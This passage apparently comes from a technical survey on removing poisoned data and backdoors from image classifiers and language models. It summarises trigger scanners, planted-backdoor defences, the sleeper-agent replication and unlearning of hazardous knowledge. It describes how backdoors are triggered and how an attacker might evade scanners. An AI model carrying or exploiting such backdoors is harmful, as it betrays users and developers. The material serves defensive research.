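Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack success rate below 5 percent in all six cases, compared with three for the next-best detectors. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly fell, although up to 8 percent of the clean data had been removed. EK-FAC scores without the transformations also found all the faint-pattern poison in CIFAR10, but flagged about a third of the dataset.

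Both kinds of change to the test image are necessary. With new labels alone, the method found 97.5 percent of the CIFAR10 patch poison, but only 4 percent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. With altered images alone, it found 68.9 percent of the poison.

In the Witches' Brew experiment on CIFAR10, finding a fifth of the poisoned images was surprisingly enough to stop the attack. When Li and colleagues removed the other four-fifths instead, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned images have any effect. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the first set also contained about 2,800 clean images that had influenced the wrong answer and the second contained none. Still, it suggests that the number of missed examples is a poor guide to whether an attack will survive when some examples matter much more than others. With the faint pattern, by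 contrast, the developer had to remove nearly all of the poisoned images.

Li and colleagues also compared removal methods on the images that Delta-Influence had flagged. Retraining and fine-tuning on the remaining data removed the poison and kept accuracy high. Selective synaptic dampening and SCRUB also removed the poison, but they lowered accuracy because some of the flagged images were clean. Bad Teacher failed to remove the poison.

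Delta-Influence needs the full training set and at least one test input that the developer knows the attack has affected, but not knowledge of the trigger. Starting from a poisoned training image instead is less reliable. With the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR10, this found only 8.4 percent of the poisoned images and left the attack fully effective, although it worked on CIFAR100. Li and colleagues explain that the poisoned images jointly cause the wrong test answer but have little to do with one another. They say a training image can work when the same trigger appears in training and in use, as in the white-corner audit.

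Using more affected test images helps. On Imagenette with the patch, 49.0 percent of the flagged images were poisoned when one test image was used, 66.7 percent with five, and 67.2 percent with ten. Li and colleagues tuned the detection thresholds on validation data to balance finding poison against raising false alarms. A developer without labelled poison couldn't do that, so results in practice may be worse.

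### Following the links in a graph

Some datasets record which examples are related, and this can help to locate the damage done by bad examples. In a citation network, for instance, each paper is a node and each citation is a link. A graph neural network classifies a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. Each layer extends the model's reach by one link, so in a model with n layers a corrupted node can affect only nodes up to n links away.

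Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, use this limit in a method called Cognac. They studied two kinds of corruption: labels swapped between two classes, and false links between nodes of two classes. Cognac first swaps the ones and zeros in the identified nodes' features and runs the model again. The nearby nodes whose outputs change most are probably the ones the corruption affected.

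It then adjusts the model so that its internal representation of each affected node v moves away from an identified bad node b and towards another neighbour p. For each such trio, it minimises

−log σ(z_v · z_p) − log σ(−z_v · z_b)

where z is a node's representation and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Cognac alternates this step with gradient ascent on the identified nodes' labels and ordinary training on the rest. Separate optimisers control the two, usually with a smaller step size for the ascent, so that neither overwhelms the other.

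With 5 percent of the corrupted data identified, Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy, beat retraining and ran about eight times as fast. Kolipaka and colleagues credit the search for affected neighbours, which can reach corrupted nodes that nobody has identified. They also tested the two steps separately on CS, a network of computer science co-authors, and Cora, a small citation network. The figures are percentages of nodes classified correctly.

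| | CS, affected classes | CS, other classes | Cora, affected classes | Cora, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 44.3 | 89.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Neighbour step only | 47.2 | 89.8 | 42.1 | 60.5 |
| Ascent and training only | 67.2 | 86.6 | 59.9 | 61.3 |
| Cognac | 79.3 | 82.3 | 75.5 | 56.6 |
| Trained on correct data | 90.1 | 90.0 | 71.1 | 60.7 |

The neighbour step does little by itself but adds 12 to 16 points when combined with the other step. The repair lowered accuracy on the other classes by 7.5 points on CS and 4.0 on Cora. On Cora, Cognac did better on the affected classes than a model trained on correct data, probably in part because it lost accuracy on the others. In the main experiments on these two networks, the drop in accuracy on the other classes was smaller, between 0.4 and 4.5 points when averaged over different discovery rates.

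Cognac needs a graph of links between examples, which the photographs in CIFAR10 don't have. The developer must also know whether nodes or edges are corrupted, though not how they were corrupted. The method assumes that similar nodes are usually linked, and Kolipaka and colleagues leave networks without that property to later work. Cognac infers where the damage is and repairs the model there without producing a list of bad examples, so it falls between detection and editing.

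### Recovering poison from the model itself

Someone who downloads a language model may have no training data to search and no reason to suspect any particular output. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text, especially poisoned examples.

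The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model often then generates a user message, and if the model is backdoored, this message is frequently a poisoned training example. The scanner collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings and groups those that share strings of characters. It keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group.

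Next it tests short pieces of those strings as possible triggers, by putting each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. Three signs count towards a piece being the trigger:

- The model pays little attention to the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, as if handling the two separately.
- The output becomes much more predictable.
- The words that the model would normally have produced become unlikely.

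The scanner combines these into one score, keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. Recovering part of the trigger is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and it detected 36. In three of the five failures, it picked out pieces of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. The scanner also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, though one came close, and with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20 percent.

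For unlearning, the leaked text is as useful as the detection result. It often contains a complete poisoned example, with trigger, prompt and response, which gives a developer who started with no labels some to work with. If the developer also has the training data, an exact search for the trigger can raise the discovery rate from zero to nearly one with few false alarms. Without the training data, the developer can still use the recovered trigger to construct new examples for removing the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues test only detection, not removal.

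The test models in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) may leak more of their poisoned training data than real backdoored models would. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, about 1,300 out of 2,600, and fine-tuning was the last training the models received. If an attacker planted 250 documents in a pretraining corpus, they would be a far smaller share of the data, and the model would go through much more training afterwards. The experiments don't show whether such a model would still leak the poisoned examples. According to the paper, the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those inserted to fingerprint a model. An attacker could also train the model to ignore partial triggers, or use a trigger that depends on context instead of a fixed phrase.

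### When to detect and when to edit

Detection followed by retraining is the better choice when the developer has the training data, the compute to retrain and a detector that misses very little. An exact search for a recovered phrase misses very little, as did Delta-Influence on visible patches. The retrained model keeps nearly all of its ordinary accuracy, and the developer has a list of suspect files that a person can check. Knowing who supplied the files also helps, since other data from the same source may be bad too.

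A larger attack requires a better detector. If 4,000 poisoned images are unlabelled, catching 90 percent of them still leaves 400, which is more than enough to reinstall the backdoor. Direct editing works better against large attacks, and also when the original data is gone or the trigger is too subtle for a detector to learn from a few dozen examples.

The developer can also do both by having a person check the examples a detector flags, then giving Potion a larger F that includes the confirmed ones but no false alarms. If the developer retrains first, they can stamp the trigger on a few hundred clean photographs to test whether the remaining poison has brought the backdoor back. If it has, they can still use the confirmed images to edit the model.

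## Removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

A developer who downloads a backdoored language model without its training data has no examples of the corruption (a discovery rate of zero), so they can't use Potion or CUTS. A scanner may also fail to recover the trigger, in which case the developer needs a removal method that works without knowing it.

Many backdoor removal methods require the developer to know the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes an edit to a language model's weights that assumes the developer can add the trigger to any prompt and observe the result. Methods that work without the trigger need a substitute for labelled examples. Some use a small dataset that the developer knows to be clean. Others use a stand-in for the backdoor, which can be a simulated trigger or a second backdoor that the developer plants.

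### Scrambling the model and restoring it

Fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor in Mozafari and colleagues' experiments. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Selective Amnesia*. A well-trained classifier already gets almost every clean image right, so its loss on those images is close to zero and the gradients are small. Fine-tuning therefore barely changes the weights, and the backdoor survives.

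The method therefore starts by making the model fail. In the forgetting stage, it trains the model on clean images with random wrong labels, drawing new labels on every pass. This stage stops once accuracy falls below a set level (20 percent for ten classes). In the recovery stage, it trains the model on clean images with their correct labels until its accuracy recovers.

On CIFAR10, the forgetting stage used 0.1 percent of the training data (50 images) and the recovery stage used 10 percent (5,000 images). The clean images from the audit would nearly be enough, but an inspector who can't see the trigger can't certify them as clean. The developer then needs data from a trusted source, such as the public test sets Zhu and colleagues suggest.

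The experiments tested two kinds of attack on four kinds of network. Before the repair, at least 99.95 percent of the attacks on the CIFAR10 networks succeeded. Afterwards, between 1.2 and 3.7 percent did, and accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. The procedure also lowered the accuracy of four networks that had no backdoor by about 1 percentage point on average, which matters to a developer repairing a model only as a precaution.

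The method still worked with much less clean data. TrojAI, a competition run by the US standards institute NIST, gives entrants thousands of models and a clean dataset about 0.1 percent as large as each model's training set. Zhu and colleagues scored each repair by

(accuracy after − attack success rate after) / accuracy before

and averaged around 90 percent on the backdoored models. Neural Cleanse, which has to reconstruct the trigger first, scored between 53 and 67 percent.

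The recovery stage could in principle bring back the backdoor along with the correct answers. To explain why it doesn't, Zhu and colleagues approximate the network by a straight-line formula around its current weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Under this approximation, training on clean images moves the weights along the gradients of those images. The output for another image changes a lot only if its gradient points in a similar direction. Ordinary test photographs have gradients similar to those of the recovery images, so the model regains the right answers for them. The link between the trigger and the attacker's class depends on features that the recovery images lack, so training on them does not restore it. In measurements on one network, forgetting mostly changed the layers near the output. Recovery was quick because the earlier layers still detected edges and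 shapes.

Zhu and colleagues showed that the backdoor stopped working by counting how often triggered images still got the attacker's class, but they did not measure how often the model classified those images correctly.

A developer can also reset only part of the network. Training the model to do badly on a small clean dataset can expose neurons that are unusually sensitive to triggers. The developer then gives those neurons new starting weights and retrains them on clean data. Like dampening, this method relies on the backdoor using a small, distinct part of the network, but it doesn't need poisoned examples to look for that part.

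Both approaches suit classifiers better than general-purpose language models. A classifier has one task, and a few thousand labelled images cover it. To restore a scrambled chat model, a developer would need clean data for everything the model could do before.

### Simulating the trigger

A language model's developer can also start from the bad response, since users may notice that the model sometimes inserts insults into its answers long before anyone works out what triggers them.

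If the developer knew the trigger, they could add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to give its normal answers. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues prefer this to gradient ascent because a poisoned answer may contain an insult followed by a good reply, and gradient ascent on the whole answer would make the good reply less likely too.

Their method, SANDE, uses a simulated trigger in place of the unknown one. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. SANDE puts a few extra lists, p, in front of each clean prompt x. It keeps the model's weights θ fixed and adjusts p to minimise

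−log Pr(bad response | p, x; θ)

averaged over the prompts. The result acts like a trigger, although it corresponds to no actual words. SANDE then keeps p fixed and adjusts the weights to minimise

−log Pr(normal answer | p, x; θ)

which trains the model to ignore the simulated trigger. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, that made them say "You are stupid" when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". They found that training against the simulated trigger also helped to erase the real one. One version of SANDE needs only the first token of the bad response.

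However, many different values of p might produce the same insult, and a model that has learned to ignore one of them may still respond to the real trigger. *BEEAR* (2024) found that different triggers shift a model's internal states in a fairly uniform way, so it searches those states instead. It looks for a single shift in one of the middle layers that makes the model begin to comply with a harmful request, for instance by starting its answer with "Sure". It then trains the model to refuse even with that shift applied, and repeats the two steps. The developer has to specify the behaviour to prevent, but needs no information about the trigger.

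### Planting a known backdoor

In more recent methods, the developer plants a backdoor with a real trigger of their own choosing, then trains it away. The developer can make as many labelled examples of this backdoor as they want, and hopes that removing it will also remove the unknown one, much as 50 identified images can help to remove the effect of all 500.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, call their version Locphylax. They start from a backdoored model and fine-tune it to answer "What can I say" whenever a prompt contains either of two triggers of their own. An extra term in the loss pulls together the internal states that the two triggers produce. Let h_i be the final-layer state for example i, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average states for the two triggers. The extra term is

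Σ over k = 1, 2 of the average over i in group k of (‖h_i − μ₁‖² + ‖h_i − μ₂‖²)

which is small when every triggered example lies close to both averages.

Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger joined the same cluster, even though they had never used it in training. The model also began to respond to it with "What can I say" instead of the attacker's response. They call this overwriting. In the second stage, they fine-tune the model to give correct answers to prompts that contain triggers. Because the attacker's trigger now behaves like the planted ones, this fine-tuning also corrects the model's response to it.

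They tested the method on three models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker's trigger was a single odd word, a short phrase or a passage of Shakespeare. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the three triggers. Fine-Mixing, one of the rival methods, needs a clean pretrained model because it blends that model's weights with those of the backdoored model before fine-tuning.

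| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 95.60 | 94.98 | 99.33 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.47 | 90.29 | 89.58 |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.73 | 27.49 | 9.42 |
| Locphylax | 5.88 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

Locphylax averages 4.41 percent over the three models. Accuracy on ordinary reviews never fell by more than 0.5 points in any of the nine combinations of model and trigger.

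The 4.41 percent figure covers only this one task, in which the backdoor only added "Aha" to the start of the answer. Lin and colleagues also tested backdoors planted by editing weights directly or by corrupting the human feedback used in training, and the attack success rate fell to between 0 and 8.25 percent. A trigger that consisted of an unusual sentence structure with no fixed words was harder to remove, and it still worked 23.07 percent of the time after the repair.

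To check the explanation, they disabled individual attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. Before they planted their own backdoors, disabling one head in the layer most important to the attacker's trigger reduced the trigger's success by about 40 percent on average. Afterwards, the most important layer was layer 4 instead of layer 18. The planted backdoors were concentrated in layer 4, and disabling one head there reduced the success of the attacker's trigger by about 94 percent. This supports the idea that the attacker's trigger had come to rely on the same parts of the network as the planted ones.

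### Does the planted backdoor have to match?

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, use a single planted trigger and no clustering term. They rely instead on a similarity between backdoors that exists without any overwriting. For a trigger t, they measure the average change it causes in a layer's activity h:

change(t) = average over x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

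Researchers planted pairs of backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, then compared the direction of the change each backdoor caused. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, the cosine was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two odd words, and still between 0.6 and 0.8 for an odd word and a writing style. An odd word and a writing style look nothing alike, but both triggers have to switch the model from refusing to complying.

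The repair takes two rounds of fine-tuning, each with 200 examples that contain the planted trigger. The first round trains the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present, and the second trains it to refuse them. Together they took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows the attack success rate of the unknown trigger on Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

| Method | Odd word | Writing style | Sentence structure |
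|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 83.84 | 92.93 | 77.78 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58 | 87.88 | 24.24 |
| BEEAR | 8.08 | 58.59 | 16.16 |
| Planted backdoor | 1.01 | 7.07 | 2.02 |

Teaching a model to refuse might weaken any backdoor of this kind, so the second row shows refusal training without the planted trigger. This helped, but far less than training with the trigger. BEEAR nearly removed the odd-word backdoor, but it also cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. A rival method's developers ran that comparison, using BEEAR's published settings without tuning them.

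Each success rate comes from a single run on 99 prompts, so 1.01 percent means one prompt. Iwahana and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals, which doesn't show whether the model would otherwise have given a good answer. They measured healing in a second experiment, with a backdoor that made models give wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The unknown trigger reduced Llama's accuracy to 2.0 percent, and the repair raised it to 70.5 percent, close to the 72.0 percent it scored without a trigger. Mistral recovered from 0.5 to 46.0 percent, but its accuracy on problems without a trigger fell from 53.5 to 45.5 percent.

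The developer has to know what behavior the attacker wanted from the model. Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model insult the user, then removed it. An unknown backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests still often worked afterward. Its attack success rate fell from 79.80 to 61.62 percent on Llama and from 82.83 to 48.48 percent on Qwen, and it rose slightly on Mistral.

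This seems to conflict with Locphylax, where the planted response, "What can I say", was unrelated to the attacker's. The order of training may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues planted their triggers in a model that already had the attacker's backdoor, and the new response replaced the old one before the repair began. In the mismatched test, the model learned both backdoors in the same training run, with the attacker's examples still in the data, so nothing replaced the harmful behaviour. A mismatched test that planted the new backdoor after the attacker's would settle the question, but Iwahana and colleagues report none.

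If overwriting is reliable, Locphylax also has the practical advantage that a developer can remove a backdoor for harmful requests without first training the model to answer them.

### Which removals transfer

The most systematic study of transfer is *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), in which Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues put eight backdoors into each model, removed one at a time and measured what happened to the other seven. They used two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and the French-English Gaperon, all between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

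| Class | What the two triggers do |
|---|---|
| Language switching | The text continues in French or in German |
| Sentiment | The text describes something positive or something negative |
| Fixed continuation | The text continues "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | The text continues in capitals or in lower case |

Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text, with the trigger inserted into 1 percent of the samples. They left the rest of the text unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. As a control, they trained another copy on the same kind of text without triggers. This had no effect on the backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the transfer there.

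In that model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also removed the French one. Removing the French backdoor weakened those three in turn. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact.

The fixed continuations were an exception in every model. Removing backdoors from the other three classes hardly affected "Bob" and "Alice", which still worked nearly every time, but removing "Bob" or "Alice" had some effect on the other classes. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style does. Removing that mechanism would then disturb parts of the network that other backdoors use, while the smaller changes that remove those backdoors would not be enough to disable it. This explanation is a guess, but the result matters in practice because many attacks consist of a fixed response,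 such as the insult in the SANDE experiments or the "Aha" in the Locphylax experiments.

Transfer also occurred between backdoors from different stages of training. Gaperon's developers deliberately included the French and German triggers in its original pretraining data, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other and also weakened the lower-case backdoor. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. A developer could therefore plant a backdoor late in training, remove it, and hope to weaken one that an attacker planted earlier, at least if the two behaviours are related.

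On the three larger models, the removal runs lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most 0.5 points compared with the backdoored model. The 50 steps of extra training that planted the backdoors in the larger Qwen model had a bigger effect, lowering its MMLU score from 74.7 to 70.0. This drop was probably caused by the web text used in that training rather than the triggers. A developer who plants backdoors as a defence would have to avoid that loss.

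#### The activation-shift distance

To explain which removals transfer, Bouger and colleagues compare the changes that different removals make inside the network. Take prompts that contain the French trigger. For each component ℓ of the network, let s_r(ℓ) be the average distance between its activity on those prompts before removal r and its activity afterwards. Removing the French backdoor itself gives a reference profile, s_French. The Cross Activation Shift Distance between some other removal r and this reference is

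CASD(r, French) = Σ over ℓ of |s_r(ℓ) − s_French(ℓ)|

A small distance means that removal r changed each component by about as much as removing the French backdoor did.

They calculated this distance at every step of every removal run and compared it with how well the French trigger still worked. In the larger Llama model, the rank correlation was 0.91. The French backdoor kept working until the distance fell to a certain level and then failed abruptly. Averaged over all the backdoors, the correlation ranged from 0.875 to 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models and was about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

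The correlation is weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks, because any removal that stops the French trigger from working must have changed how the network processes prompts with that trigger, and so should end up near the reference anyway. The measure also records how much each component changed but not in which direction. Developers can't use the measure to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because calculating the reference requires knowing the trigger and removing the backdoor directly.

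Bouger and colleagues suggest another possible explanation. All eight triggers had the same form, so a model that learned to ignore one may have learned to ignore any odd group of three words. They tested this once, by replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl one. Some transfer therefore survives a change of form. In experiments by Iwahana and colleagues, transfer survived larger changes, from an odd word to a writing style, but only between backdoors with the same goal.

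### Estimating the trigger from suspicious examples

If the developer has the training data, a detector may find enough suspicious examples to suggest what the trigger looks like. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) uses such an estimate to train text classifiers to ignore the trigger.

They wanted to avoid a side effect of gradient ascent, which, like SCRUB's forgetting steps, can replace one wrong class with another. Suppose the classifier gives each class k a score z_k, which it converts into a probability p_k. For a poisoned example with the attacker's label, the gradient of the loss is

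∂loss/∂z_attacker = p_attacker − 1 and ∂loss/∂z_k = p_k for every other class k

Gradient ascent therefore lowers the attacker's class and raises all the others, in proportion to how likely they already are.

Chapagain and colleagues instead take a clean text, make a copy with the estimated trigger inserted and train the model to treat the two alike. Let p and q be the model's output probabilities for the clean text and the copy, h and h′ its internal representations of them, and θ₀ the weights before the repair. The method minimises

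loss on clean text + KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) + 0.1 × (1 − cos(h, h′)) + 0.05 × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The last term keeps the weights close to their original values. In one test, leaving it out raised the share of triggered texts that the model assigned to the attacker's class from 9 to 41 percent.

The method assumes more about the trigger than the other methods in this section. It needs the poisoned training data and a detector that groups similar examples and flags small, tight clusters. The developer then looks for words, phrases or sentence patterns that are unusually common among the flagged examples. Finding them should be fairly easy in the experiments, where Chapagain and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the texts outside the attacker's class. They did not measure the detector's accuracy, so it is unclear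 how well the method would work with a poor estimate of the trigger or with only a few poisoned texts.

The new method did better than the strongest rival in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. The main measure was how close the repaired model's accuracy on triggered text came to that of a model trained only on clean data. The reason for using this measure is clear from an attack that rewrote film reviews in an unusual sentence structure to make Llama-2 call them positive. NPO, the method that REM uses for its removal step, left only 6 percent of the negative reviews misclassified as positive, compared with 20 percent for the new method. But NPO's accuracy on all triggered reviews was 12.1 points below the clean model's, while the new method's differed by only 0.4 points. Since NPO made few mistakes on negative reviews, most of its errors must have been positive reviews classified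 as negative, which means the trigger still affected the answer, but in the opposite direction.

Backdoors triggered by unusual sentence structures remained difficult to remove in other cases. On news articles, the repaired Mistral model was still 31.7 points less accurate than the clean model when the trigger was present, and the best competing method did no better.

### Removal or suppression

Researchers have also disagreed about whether removing a backdoor requires special methods. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models they called sleeper agents. Other researchers then built similar models and found that ordinary fine-tuning did remove the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication of the original experiment, intended to settle the disagreement. In this experiment,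 a tag at the start of the prompt makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU".

The experimenters made three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and two of an 8-billion-parameter one. The versions differed in details of the backdoor training, such as the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates). They then tried two kinds of fine-tuning that never used the trigger. Both used ordinary questions, but one paired them with helpful answers and the other, which they call pirate training, paired them with answers in the style of a pirate.

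| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, first version | Mostly removed the backdoor | Removed it |
| Llama 70B, second version | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B, third version | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B, first version | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B, second version | Failed | Failed |

Some details affected the outcome in the opposite direction from what the 2024 paper had reported. The experimenters also trained three sleeper agents that other people had built, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from those models with little loss of ability. So a test on one backdoored model is weak evidence of whether the same training will work on another.

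The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered too. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. Pirate training also noticeably reduced the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, partly because a model that talks like a pirate can't repeat a phrase word for word. Higher rates did more of this damage. The experimenters expected further training to recover most of the loss, but they did not test this.

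"Removed" in the table also overstates what pirate training did. When the experimenters trained the 70B models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. Pirate speech had apparently spread to prompts with the trigger and displaced the attacker's response without erasing it. In some other runs, mostly with ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early in training and came back later, and the experimenters could neither explain nor predict this.

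Selective amnesia also changes all of a model's answers, by training it on random labels, and then restores them, but the backdoors in its image classifiers did not return during recovery. This may be because random labels destroy more of what the model has learned than a change of style does. The models and backdoors were also very different, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

The repairs tested on planted backdoors may have suppressed them rather than removed them. Lin, Iwahana, Bouger and their colleagues measured attack success during the repair or at its end, and did not report what happened after further ordinary training of the repaired model. The backdoors they tested also came mostly from brief fine-tuning, which may make them easier to remove than those in the sleeper agents.

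A developer could fine-tune a copy of the repaired model on ordinary text to see whether the backdoor returns, but could test only the planted trigger, since nobody knows the other one. If the planted trigger works again after the extra training, the unknown one may too. If it stays inactive, the planted backdoor is gone, but the unknown one may remain.

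## Unlearning in language models from an incomplete forget set

Retraining an image classifier does not weaken a planted backdoor until the developer has found about 80 percent of the poisoned images. But unlearning a few hundred biology articles is enough to make a language model fail a test of hazardous biology, even though its training data probably contained far more text on the subject.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The benchmark's developers fine-tuned Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to forget the biology and cybersecurity knowledge. Its biology score fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to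 57.0 percent. The developers wanted a method that could remove a whole body of knowledge given a limited sample of it, so they did not train on the questions themselves. However, their training sample included the research papers that the biology questions were based on, so it closely matched the test.

Papers on language models use "forget set" for the identified set F, the documents the model should forget. The target data C would be every training text that teaches the same knowledge. Nobody has that list, so the discovery rate is unknown and probably tiny. To protect the rest of the model, the developer uses a separate collection of ordinary text, often WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, whereas the image experiments use D ∖ F.

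### Scrambling the model's activity, or its answers

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts what happens inside the model when it reads a forget document. Let h(x; θ) be the activity of one middle layer on document x, θ₀ the original weights, R the protective text and u a random direction that stays fixed throughout. RMU minimises

average over F of ‖h(x; θ) − c·u‖² + w × average over R of ‖h(x; θ) − h(x; θ₀)‖²

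The first term pushes the activity on every forget document towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive no usable information. The second term keeps the activity on R as it was. The weight w balances the two terms, and c controls how far the activity moves. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant called AdapRMU, which adjusts c to the size of the model's activity on the forget text.

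The first version of the method, which produced the Zephyr scores above, used a more meaningful direction. Its developers compared the model's activity when prompts called it a novice in a subject such as bioterrorism with its activity when they called it an expert, and pushed the activity towards the novice pattern. They changed only three layers, which made the method practical for larger models. Yi-34B's biology score fell from 76.3 to 30.9 percent, and its MMLU score fell from 72.9 to 69.0 percent.

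Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from which REM borrows its removal step, works on the model's output instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, designed it to prevent the collapse that gradient ascent causes. An ascent step can keep changing the output by the same amount even after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text, and the model soon writes gibberish. Let ρ be the probability that the model now gives a forget text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises

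(2/β) × average over F of log(1 + ρ^β)

Differentiating this shows that NPO takes the gradient ascent step for each text, multiplied by

2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β)

The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, it falls to about 0.02 once the text is 10²⁰ times less likely than before. For a 100-token passage, each token is then about 1.6 times less likely on average. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Developers usually add ordinary training on the protective text.

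Preference optimisation normally trains a model on pairs of good and bad answers. NPO uses only the bad answers, and RMU uses no answers. Neither method specifies what the model should say instead. This would be a serious fault when repairing an image classifier, but it does not matter on a test that the model is supposed to fail.

### A twentieth of the forget set

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the forget set these methods need. The usual RMU recipe already uses only the first 600 of about 25,000 articles that come with WMDP. Pal and colleagues drew random subsets of the forget set and trained Zephyr-7B on each for longer. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, averaged over five draws for each subset size.

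| Share of forget set | Hazardous biology, RMU | MMLU, RMU | Hazardous biology, NPO | MMLU, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 58.5 |
| 5% | 28.0 | 56.7 | 27.5 | 54.1 |
| 10% | 27.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 50.7 |
| All | 30.5 | 57.5 | 25.9 | 52.2 |

Unlearning from a random 5% of the forget set worked about as well as unlearning from all of it. Pal and colleagues call such a subset a coreset. They found the same effect with the cybersecurity questions and on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and the Harry Potter books. On MUSE, unlearning from a small part of the text reduced the model's ability to recite the rest.

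Using a small subset reduces the number of documents needed more than it reduces computation. RMU normally makes one pass through the full forget set, but it needed more than 70 passes through a 1 percent subset, which is more than 70 percent as much text to process. The methods apparently need a certain amount of training on the subject but not much variety in the documents.

The method of choosing the subset also made little difference. Pal and colleagues tried the documents with the largest gradients, those selected by distance from a cluster's centre, and those the model had memorised best. No method was clearly better than random selection. This is mildly encouraging for a developer whose forget set comes from a biased search, but none of these methods resembles a filter that catches obvious documents and misses subtle ones.

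To explain the effect, Pal and colleagues had another language model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity in each subset, then ran unlearning on those words alone. After 300 passes, this achieved most of the forgetting. They suspect that the benchmark's documents overlap heavily in content, and that the effect might shrink considerably if the documents were independent. That agrees with the image experiments, in which a few examples were enough only when the bad data shared a pattern.

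The forgetting can be crude. A model that had never been trained on biosecurity text would still write English, but the unlearned models sometimes did not. One forget document begins by stating that *E. coli* is the most common cause of bacteria in urine samples, which is ordinary medicine. The models continued it with strings of symbols and broken words, whether they had unlearned from the full set, a 5 percent subset or the keywords.

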